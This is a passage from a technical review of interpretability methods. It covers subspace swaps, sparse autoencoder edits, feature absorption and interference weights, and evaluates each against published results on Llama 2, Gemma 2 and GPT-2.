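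In the language model, however, the researchers could split the subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words. Each swap had copied both identities, and later layers could work out the entailment from them. A perfect score therefore did not show that the model had already computed the entailment at that layer. In the small network, the researchers could not split the subspaces for the two equalities this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed the equalities.

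The search can work despite polysemantic neurons because it looks for directions instead of neurons. Superposition is harder to deal with, because the search measures and edits along the same perpendicular directions. In the earlier example, a plane stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.5, 0.87), and a linear readout can recover both exactly. To leave the reading of "happy" unchanged, a swap along one direction must use (1, 0). Suppose the base is happy but not a cat, with activation (0.5, 0.87), and the source is neither, with activation (0, 0). The reading of "cat" is zero in both, so the swap should leave it at zero, but it produces (0, 0.87), which gives "cat" a reading of −0.5.

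The error arises because "happy" contributes to the difference between the two inputs along (1, 0). A swap could avoid this error by measuring the difference between the inputs along the readout direction of "cat" and adding the result along the storage direction of "cat". But this works for every feature only if there are no more features than dimensions.

### Changing one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a test of how well swaps separate related facts. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. They used it on Llama 2 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

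Suppose the target attribute is a city's continent. The model normally completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". At the last token of "Paris", the researcher replaces the part of the residual stream said to hold the continent with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

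The cause score is how often the target attribute changes to the source's value, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes keep the base's values. Huang and colleagues average the two into a combined score. An edit that did nothing would have a combined score of about 50%, because it would leave nearly all the other attributes unchanged but almost never change the target.

The cause and isolation scores in this table are for cities outside the training data. The last column averages the combined score over all five kinds of entity, also for entities outside the training data.

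| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Combined, all entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 42% | 35% | 40% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 24% | 82% | 49% |
| Linear probe | 46% | 52% | 49% |
| Selected coordinates | 61% | 53% | 52% |
| Distributed alignment search | 73% | 51% | 57% |
| Selected coordinates, trained for isolation too | 60% | 64% | 54% |
| Distributed alignment search, trained for isolation too | 57% | 90% | 60% |

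The first three methods do no better overall than leaving the model unchanged. Distributed alignment search changes the target most often, but it also changes other attributes about half the time. When Huang and colleagues trained it with a penalty for changing other attributes, isolation for cities rose from 51% to 90%, while the cause score fell from 73% to 57%. A better choice of subspace could therefore have avoided many of the off-target effects.

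The penalty sometimes removed most of the intended effect. For a city's language, tested on familiar cities with new prompts, it raised the isolation score from 28% to 90% but cut the cause score from 54% to 20%. All five methods that used labelled attributes or predicted outputs had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate.

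Overlapping directions could explain why country and language change together. But the model might also compute the language from the country, in which case a swap that changes Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. Huang and colleagues call such changes ripple effects. This explanation doesn't work for latitude and longitude, since neither determines the other, though the model may store them together as a single location. The test measures only the model's answers, so it can't distinguish these explanations. One could check whether the reading of "language" changes immediately after the swap, before later layers can compute it from the country.

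Superposition would matter more when the swapped subspace is larger. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation, and for most attributes 512 or 2,048 dimensions gave the best combined score. If the model's features outnumber its dimensions and spread evenly through the space, any subspace of k out of m dimensions contains, on average, a share k/m of each feature's squared length. Swapping 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions would then move the reading of a typical unrelated feature about halfway to its value in the source, while swapping 128 would move it about 3% of the way. If the features left part of the space empty, a well-chosen subspace could avoid the unrelated ones.

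The isolation score would not reflect most of this damage because, for a city, it covers only the five other attributes in the test. It leaves out anything else the activation may represent, such as the tone of the passage.

Some low scores have simpler causes. For verbs outside the training data, distributed alignment search with the isolation penalty changed the target only 9% of the time, and about 1% of the time when the target was the past tense. Nearly every verb has a different past tense, so a subspace learned from some verbs may not work for others. Linear probes also failed completely to predict the past tense of new verbs.

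Isolation also improved with depth. For a city's country, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, although the residual stream has the same width at both layers. A shortage of dimensions would explain this improvement only if the model stores fewer features at layer 16.

### How a swap can work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can have the predicted effect without changing the part of the activation that the model normally uses. They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x from its input to its output through three hidden units:

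h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it is always zero on natural inputs. Only the third carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the possible swaps are:

| Part swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
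| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row lies halfway between the first two units. The two inputs differ along this direction because the first unit is 1 for one input and 5 for the other. The swap splits that difference evenly between the first two units, so the second rises from 0 to 2 and adds 4 to the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries x, but the third unit carries x, and the swap leaves it unchanged.

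Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in the MLPs of language models. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output to the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations therefore do not affect later computation. Some of those dimensions are likely to track any concept present in the MLP's input, and a search can combine them with a dormant direction that does affect the output.

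They looked for an example in a task where the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

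Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction that would reverse this signal, first in the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and more than 100% means it prefers the wrong name. The table also gives the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

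| Part swapped | MLP: preference reduced by | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference reduced by | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that can affect the relevant later computation | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that later layers cannot read. Swapping the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in both comparisons. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name-choosing heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

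In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that made the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. These directions also stopped working without the part that has no effect on later layers. A similar mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

None of this requires superposition. The toy network stores one feature in three dimensions, and the MLP has spare dimensions. Superposition contributes only indirectly, by giving researchers a reason to search arbitrary directions when single neurons are hard to interpret.

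### A dispute over what counts as an illusion

The five researchers who introduced distributed alignment search and two colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger et al., 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and think these directions reveal how networks spread information over many neurons.

Wu and colleagues first argue that the test would reject even the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part with no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use only the remainder for the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

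That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, because they swap the whole subspace along which it points. The hidden units are then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the direction look more illusory, but here it removes the loss of effect entirely. However, the misleading direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also passes Makelov and colleagues' test. The part of it that affects the output points the same way as the part of the third unit's direction that does, so swapping it also gives 5. The test therefore can't be used to tell good directions from bad ones in a network with only one output number.

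Wu and colleagues also argue, independently of this calculation, that natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have components along some of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the label depends on which units one starts with. Rotating the toy network's hidden units can put the misleading direction in the place of the third unit. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with other components, which seem to have different functions.

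The two groups also disagree about how strong the language-model evidence is. Wu and colleagues regard the search as a failure because the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers, compared with accuracies of about 85% in their own work on the model Alpaca. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the preference for that name by about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues think such a reduction still matters, because several components often contribute to the same signal and three reductions of this size could together change the answer.

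A more serious weakness of the factual experiment in GPT-2 XL is that Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that the direction may not work for any other pair. Such a swap tests only whether the model returns the answer from the source.

Their measurements agree on the names task. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed 70% of answers through the residual stream but only 4% through the MLP. They also found that no attention head in the layer carried the position signal alone, so even this simple signal is spread over several heads.

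The MLP could still contain two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel each other's effects. A swap could separate them, in which case the learned direction would reflect real structure. Makelov and colleagues doubt that this is common. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. If such a direction exists whatever the weights are, finding one is little evidence of what the model has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which has to carry all the information passed on at a token position, and checking the result with other experiments.

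### What happens when the map can be any function

Distributed alignment search assumes that a rotation can separate the variables. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, but a network could store some variables in more complicated ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when any reversible function can replace the rotation.

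They proved that a suitable function then exists for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, under a few further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must give every input a different activation and, for each possible output, must have some activation that leads to it. It must also be possible to match the order of the algorithm's steps to the order of the layers.

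Roughly, the proof works because each activation comes from only one input, so the function can look up the algorithm's variables for that input and place them in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The swap always succeeds, but only because the function itself computes the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of overfitting, and that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function or that it will work on new inputs.

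In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, training often found a nonlinear function that worked on new inputs. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the names task. Nonlinear functions reached almost perfect interchange accuracy on all of these models, even with random initial weights. This included the two smallest models, which cannot do the task even after training. On the equality task, the most complex functions exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network. However, accuracy stayed near 50% for a hypothesis in which the network simply copies the first input. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to functions that were too small.

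In the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose along with the model's own performance. A high score with a rotation is therefore much better evidence about the model than the same score with an unrestricted function. But it still doesn't single out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several different algorithms can match the same network.

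This makes superposition hard to test. In the theory that Shi and colleagues review, accurately recovering overlapping features can require a nonlinear decoder, so a rotation may fail to separate variables that the network keeps separate. But success with an unrestricted nonlinear function would show very little. A reasonable compromise is to allow only decoders with some independent justification, such as those that assume only a few features are active, and to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

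### Concepts stored on circles

Even a linear method can swap too few dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another, and a circle takes two dimensions to represent. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

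Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is three steps around the circle, at (−0.90, 0.43). If a researcher replaces only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's, the result is (−0.90, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates gives Thursday.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location, but the two coordinates of a weekday depend on each other, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

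Whether the weekdays are in superposition depends on how we count features. If each day is a separate feature, seven features share a plane. Their directions overlap, but a decoder can tell them apart because only one is present at a time, so they meet both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions. If "day of the week" is a single two-dimensional feature, it has the plane to itself and the weekdays are not in superposition. Engels and colleagues prefer this second description. They suggest that an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each in its own small subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the others.

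The choice affects how we interpret an off-target effect. In the circle above, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so steering towards Monday would also raise the reading of Tuesday. This may reflect that the two days are next to each other, even though it looks like interference.

The meaning of the points between the days is less clear. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles represent time as continuous. The title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) suggests separate days instead of a continuous loop. For one analysis, the researchers took 49,678 passages of ordinary text that ended in a weekday, replaced that word with each of the seven days in turn, and compared the activations. If the surrounding text shifts all seven points together, a point can end up between two days without representing a time between them. Copying the weekday subspace from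 another passage would then copy part of that shift along with the day.

### One concept along several directions

A model may also represent the same concept along different directions in different settings. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of selected attention heads while a model infers a task from examples. Adding such a vector to the activations in another run can make the model perform the task. They found that the vector extracted from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to the one extracted from multiple-choice questions for the same concept.

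An experiment that uses only one question format could miss most of the model's other ways of representing a concept. If a researcher ablates a direction she found with open-ended questions and the model still answers multiple-choice questions correctly, she might conclude that the concept plays no causal role in those answers, when the model is using another direction to represent it.

Superposition does not cause this difficulty. The function vectors are nearly perpendicular, so editing one should barely change a linear reading of the other. Storing extra directions uses up room, though, and could increase crowding elsewhere in the model.

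Opiełka and colleagues also found representations that changed less between formats. They selected attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats, and combined those outputs into concept vectors. These heads were in similar layers to the ones used for function vectors, but were mostly different heads. For steering, function vectors worked better when the new questions had the same format as the ones used to extract them, while concept vectors transferred better to other formats and languages. A function vector may therefore represent how to do a task in a particular format as well as the concept involved, in which case the near-right angle is partly due to the difference in format. Repeating a swap with the same concept in a second format would show whether the swapped component represents the concept itself or only its use in one format.

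## Experiments that intervene on learned dictionary features

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis and many training examples for each concept, and the subspace it finds may also carry unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of tens of thousands of unlabelled entries, each a single direction. If each direction matched one feature of the model, a researcher could change one entry and leave everything else alone. Much of the evidence for such a match is that people can describe what activates an entry. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, and the higher levels require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

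### Changing one entry

An experiment begins by passing an activation h through the encoder to get the entries z. The dictionary D and the offset c rebuild the activation imperfectly, which leaves an error e:

h = Dz + c + e

The researcher changes one entry from zᵢ to zᵢ′, rebuilds the activation and lets the rest of the model run. If she adds the error back, the new activation is

h′ = h + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

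where dᵢ is the direction of entry i. This is steering along dᵢ by an amount that depends on the encoder. If the next layer reads another feature along vⱼ, that reading changes by (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)(vⱼ·dᵢ), exactly as in the cross-talk formula. Nothing about learning a dictionary makes this dot product zero.

If a researcher drops the reconstruction error, the activation changes even when she edits no dictionary entries. With the ordinary autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues, this would discard 15% of the variance. A fair baseline is then a run that uses the reconstructed activation without edits. Keeping the error avoids this loss, but the error may contain part of the concept she is trying to remove.

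Ablating a dictionary entry avoids one problem with projecting out a direction. In the plane with three arrows, projecting out the first arrow weakened feature 2 even when feature 1 was absent. This happened because of a false reading for feature 1, which the encoder's ReLU sets to zero, so ablating the entry for feature 1 correctly does nothing. When features 1 and 2 are both present, however, each entry is ½. If we set the first to zero, keep the reconstruction error and encode the result again, the entry for feature 2 rises from ½ to ¾. The edit therefore has an off-target effect even though the dictionary contains exactly the right directions.

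The researcher then measures the intended effect, such as whether a new name appears in the answer, and as many unintended effects as she can. These might include changes in accuracy on other tasks, in other entries, and in perplexity on ordinary text.

### A model tuned around a less crowded dictionary

Miller and colleagues tested whether reducing the overlap between entries makes such edits cleaner, a question their theorem could not settle. They started with a dictionary of 65,536 entries for the residual stream after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, with 20 entries active at a time. They trained it further on mathematical word problems and added an orthogonality penalty to the loss:

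λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

Computing this for every pair of entries would have been too slow, so they used a random sample of 1,024 at each training step. They then froze the directions and tuned the language model while passing all information at that layer through the dictionary, without adding the reconstruction error back. They repeated the procedure with λ at 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

The main test used 12 entries that stood for men's first names and 30 word problems about a man. Replacing each name with each of the other 11 in every problem gave 3,960 swaps. Wherever the old name's entry was active, the researchers set it to zero and inserted the new name's direction with a strength of 200. The correct new name appeared in 74.9% of outputs under the strictest penalty and 62.2% without the penalty. The share of correct answers did not differ significantly. In another swap, the researchers replaced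 the entry for "Mike" with one that responded to aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still correctly calculated that he would write 624 pages of letters a year.

They also compared each edited answer with the model's ordinary answer, measuring the share of the ordinary answer's tokens that reappeared in the same order (higher is better) and how far the distribution of active dictionary entries had shifted (lower is better).

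| Penalty λ | Tokens kept in order | Shift in active entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Both intermediate penalties scored worse than no penalty on both measures, although the directions overlapped less and the new name appeared more often. The strictest penalty scored best, but only slightly, and its confidence intervals for the share of tokens that were kept overlap with those for no penalty. The penalty therefore made the intended change more reliable, but there is much weaker evidence that it reduced unintended changes, which are what the theory is about.

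Results for other concepts were also mixed. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals, such as a dog for a rabbit, the strictest penalty raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 72.5% and the share of tokens kept from 76.1% to 81.9%, but the new animal appeared about as often as it did without the penalty. For locations, the share of tokens kept barely changed, but the active entries shifted less. When they repeated the name swaps in Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, the new name again appeared more often under stricter penalties, and the old name remained less often.

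Under the strictest penalty setting, the model used only about two thirds as many dictionary entries as it did without the penalty. A smaller set of features can overlap less simply because it is smaller, so the swaps may be cleaner partly because the model represents fewer things.

The task was also easy, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the name of the man in a word problem has no bearing on the arithmetic. A harder test would change a concept that shares later steps with the behaviour it should leave alone. The tuned model also differs from the original Gemma 2 2B, because its weights have changed to suit the dictionary. A clean swap in the tuned model therefore shows how to build a model that is easier to edit, but does not show what caused an answer in the model that people use.

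### When an entry stays silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and examined the activation at the new word. They used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2.

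One dictionary for layer 3 had an entry that seemed to represent "starts with S". When used to classify such words, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed words and no false alarms. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the S. Another entry, which responded to variants of the word "short", activated instead.

Chanin and colleagues ablated each active entry in turn and measured the logit of the correct letter (the model's score for it before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" entry changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other entry changed it by well under 0.5. The direction of the "short" entry had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the similarity for the main S entry. But the "short" entry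 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" entry and ablated what was left, so the specific "short" entry had absorbed the general S feature.

The rule that encourages sparse entries also encourages absorption. Suppose the direction s for "starts with S" and the direction t for the word "short" are perpendicular and have length one. Whenever t is present, so is s. A dictionary with separate entries for s and t needs both to be active to rebuild the activation s + t. It can instead store s + t in the "short" entry and switch off the S entry for that word. This rebuilds every activation just as well, with only one active entry for "short". If that entry's direction must have length one, its activation rises to 1.41, which is still less than the total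 of 2 for separate entries.

Here is what remains of the activation for "short" after ablation with each dictionary:

| Entry set to zero | Left by the dictionary with separate entries | Left by the dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | t | s + t |
| "Short" | s | nothing |

A researcher who used the dictionary with absorption would find that ablating "starts with S" does not affect the spelling of "short", and might conclude that the model doesn't use the first-letter feature for this word. She would also find that ablating "short" ruins the spelling, and might conclude that the model relies on the word's identity instead. Both effects are real, but the conclusions are wrong because the features' labels are inaccurate.

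This failure can occur without superposition. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with four entries recovered all the features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its entry sometimes switched off only partly. With both features at strength 1, the entry's activation was 0.22 instead of 1, so ablating it would have removed only part of the general feature. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone.

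"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Its measure counts only cases in which the main entries are completely inactive and a single other entry clearly dominates, so it probably misses many. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model will answer, so ablation at the original word has little effect.

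Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the first letter that the model reported. They set the entry for the true letter to zero and the entry for another letter to its usual active value. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this edit often changed the answer, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though they did not show that absorption was the cause.

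### Dictionaries that divide concepts differently

A concept can also be split between several entries. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one entry for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless if the researcher knows about both. But if she finds and ablates only the lowercase entry, she would see no effect on a word such as "London" and would underestimate the role of the first letter.

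How finely a dictionary splits concepts depends on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2. They asked whether a large enough dictionary would give a unique, complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

One experiment tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding entries to it from a larger one. Some entries made the rebuilt activation more accurate, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. About 657 entries in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. Other entries made the rebuilt activation less accurate because they duplicated information already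 in the smaller dictionary, and they helped only if they replaced the older entries.

Some of these replacements resembled several old entries at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can give each colour and each shape its own entry, and activate two of them for a blue square. With nine entries, it can store every combination and activate only one. The sparsity rule favours the larger dictionary, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. To ablate "blue" in the larger dictionary, a researcher would have to find all three blue entries, and ablating each one would also remove a shape.

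Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This second dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. But given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

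If ablating the Einstein entry makes the model less likely to mention Germany, whether that counts as an off-target effect depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. With the large dictionary, Germany looks like a separate concept that the edit has damaged, whereas with the smaller one it is part of what the edit removed. The measured change in output is the same in both cases, but the causal claim used to describe it differs. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

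Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Miller and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned substantially different entries. Researchers usually match entries between dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions, but matched entries may affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also testing whether ablating each one has the same effect. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

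*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows an extreme case of the problem. It used artificial data with known features to compare a good autoencoder with a deliberately poor one, and for each of 22 features it ablated the dictionary entry closest in direction. With the good autoencoder, the typical ablation moved the intended feature 169 times as much as everything else. With the poor one, 17 of the 22 matched entries never became active when their feature was present on its own, so ablating them did nothing. Comparing directions tests what an entry adds to the activation, but not when the entry becomes active, which depends on the encoder.

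Some dictionary experiments are still informative despite these problems. If changing an entry changes the output, the model is sensitive to that direction on that input. Concluding that the associated concept matters requires more evidence. A null result is especially hard to interpret, since another entry may carry the concept.

### Dictionaries compared with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best tool available. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. It compared ways of locating a causal variable on tasks that included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, the names task about Mary and John, and the questions about cities from *RAVEL*. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

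Each method turns an activation into a set of features and selects the ones that should hold the variable. The benchmark then tests the selected features with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search did best, while dictionary features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation.

The second result is more surprising, because autoencoders are meant to find better axes than the ordinary coordinates. The comparison with distributed alignment search is less fair, since that method is trained to find a specific variable, while a dictionary has to describe everything in the activation. Still, the dictionary that Huang and colleagues tested on *RAVEL* also did poorly.

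The benchmark's organisers then invited other researchers to improve on these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team made significant gains in locating causal variables, using methods that project the activation onto a few dimensions and allow nonlinear functions. This suggests that methods limited to linear subspaces can be improved on. However, Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear function can produce successful swaps even in an untrained model, so methods that report such gains also need to be tested on a model with random weights.

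### Suppressing a concept

Dictionaries look better in a study of concept suppression, where the goal is to make a model lose one concept while keeping others. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on five datasets for classifying news topics, emotions, parts of speech, types of named entity and Wikipedia categories. They suppressed one class at a time and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on that class than on the others. In the best case, this difference would equal the model's full accuracy on the target class.

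The simplest method, full masking, finds the coordinates or dictionary entries that are most active for the target concept and sets them to zero. Partial methods take account of how active each one is. Fereidouni and colleagues proposed one that estimates the probability πᵢ(x) that a value x came from concept i rather than one of the others:

πᵢ(x) = p(x | cᵢ) / Σₘ p(x | cₘ)

It then multiplies the value by 1 − πᵢ(x). Suppose an entry has the value 50, and this value is six times as common in sports news as in business news and never occurs for the other two topics. Then π is 6/7 for sports and 1/7 for business, so suppressing sports reduces the value to about 7, while suppressing business reduces it only to about 43. Values far from the concept's usual range do not change.

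They compared four dictionaries with the model's own coordinates on Gemma 2 2B, using five datasets and two measures of selectivity, for a total of 40 comparisons. Their partial method was more selective on the dictionary than on the model's coordinates in 38 comparisons, and AURA, an existing partial method, was in all 40. Full masking was more selective on the dictionary in only 19. The table gives results for one dictionary with about 65,000 entries, of which 93 were active on average. Selectivity is the extra loss of accuracy on the target class, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

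| Method and location | News: selectivity | News: rise in perplexity | Parts of speech: selectivity | Parts of speech: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, coordinates | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Partial, dictionary | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Full masking, coordinates | 0.10 | 16.9 | 0.12 | 22.9 |
| Full masking, dictionary | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.00 | 1.7 |

Fully masking dictionary entries hurt the model's performance on ordinary text much less than fully masking coordinates. But when the target was a part of speech, the other parts of speech lost just as much accuracy. Many entries still respond to several concepts. In a smaller dictionary, all four parts of speech shared about 18% of their 80 most active entries, compared with about 38% for the model's coordinates.

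The dictionary had no consistent advantage when entries were set to zero, which is the usual form of ablation in causal analysis. The partial methods show that concepts are easier to separate in a dictionary than in the model's own coordinates, but they use labelled examples of every class. Fereidouni and colleagues did not compare these methods with a supervised subspace, which did best in the benchmark. Their measure of selectivity covers only the other classes in the same dataset. Perplexity partly fills this gap, but a small average rise could hide a large effect on a rare concept.

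### Tracing connections between features

Researchers also want to know how features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a dictionary that imitates a model's MLPs. Each entry reads from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. For a single prompt, they fixed the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their original values. Each entry's input was then a sum of contributions from earlier entries and from the tokens, so they could graph which entries affected which.

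The dictionary doesn't reproduce each MLP's output exactly, so the graph also has error nodes, which stand for the part it misses. An error node can affect later features and the answer, but the graph doesn't show what caused it. The replacement score measures the share of the influence on the output that travels from the input tokens through dictionary features rather than coming from error nodes. The best dictionary tested on an 18-layer model scored 0.61, so features left roughly two fifths of the influence unexplained.

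Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output responded as predicted. This test is important because the graphs describe an imitation of the model, and the model itself only indirectly. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

A graph for one prompt doesn't show what the same features do on other prompts. A researcher would need the connections between all features to learn that, and superposition adds many connections that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

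The three arrows in a plane again give a simple example. The network stores the features with W and reads them with Wᵀ, so the effective connections between input and output features are

WᵀW =

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Output B | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Output C | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The network's task is only to copy each feature, so the three connections of 1 are useful. The six connections of −½ exist only because the arrows are not perpendicular. A network with three dimensions would not have them.

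These connections are causal. Increasing A lowers the reading of B, and an intervention would correctly detect this. But the result does not show that the network has learned a rule by which A suppresses B, because an intervention alone cannot show whether an effect helps the network do anything.

Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to separate useful connections from interference weights. One compares the actual connections with those the network would learn if every feature had its own dimension. The other removes each connection and measures the change in loss. Removing a useful connection should raise the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it unchanged or lowers it. In small networks trained from different random starting weights, useful connections tended to be similar across networks, while interference weights differed.

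Interference weights can be as large as some useful connections, so ignoring small connections does not reliably remove them. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in networks trained to compute new features instead of copying old ones, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. A real one-layer language model seems to have the same overlap. Guesses about which connections were useful improved when they took account of how often a connection has an effect and how strongly it affects active features.

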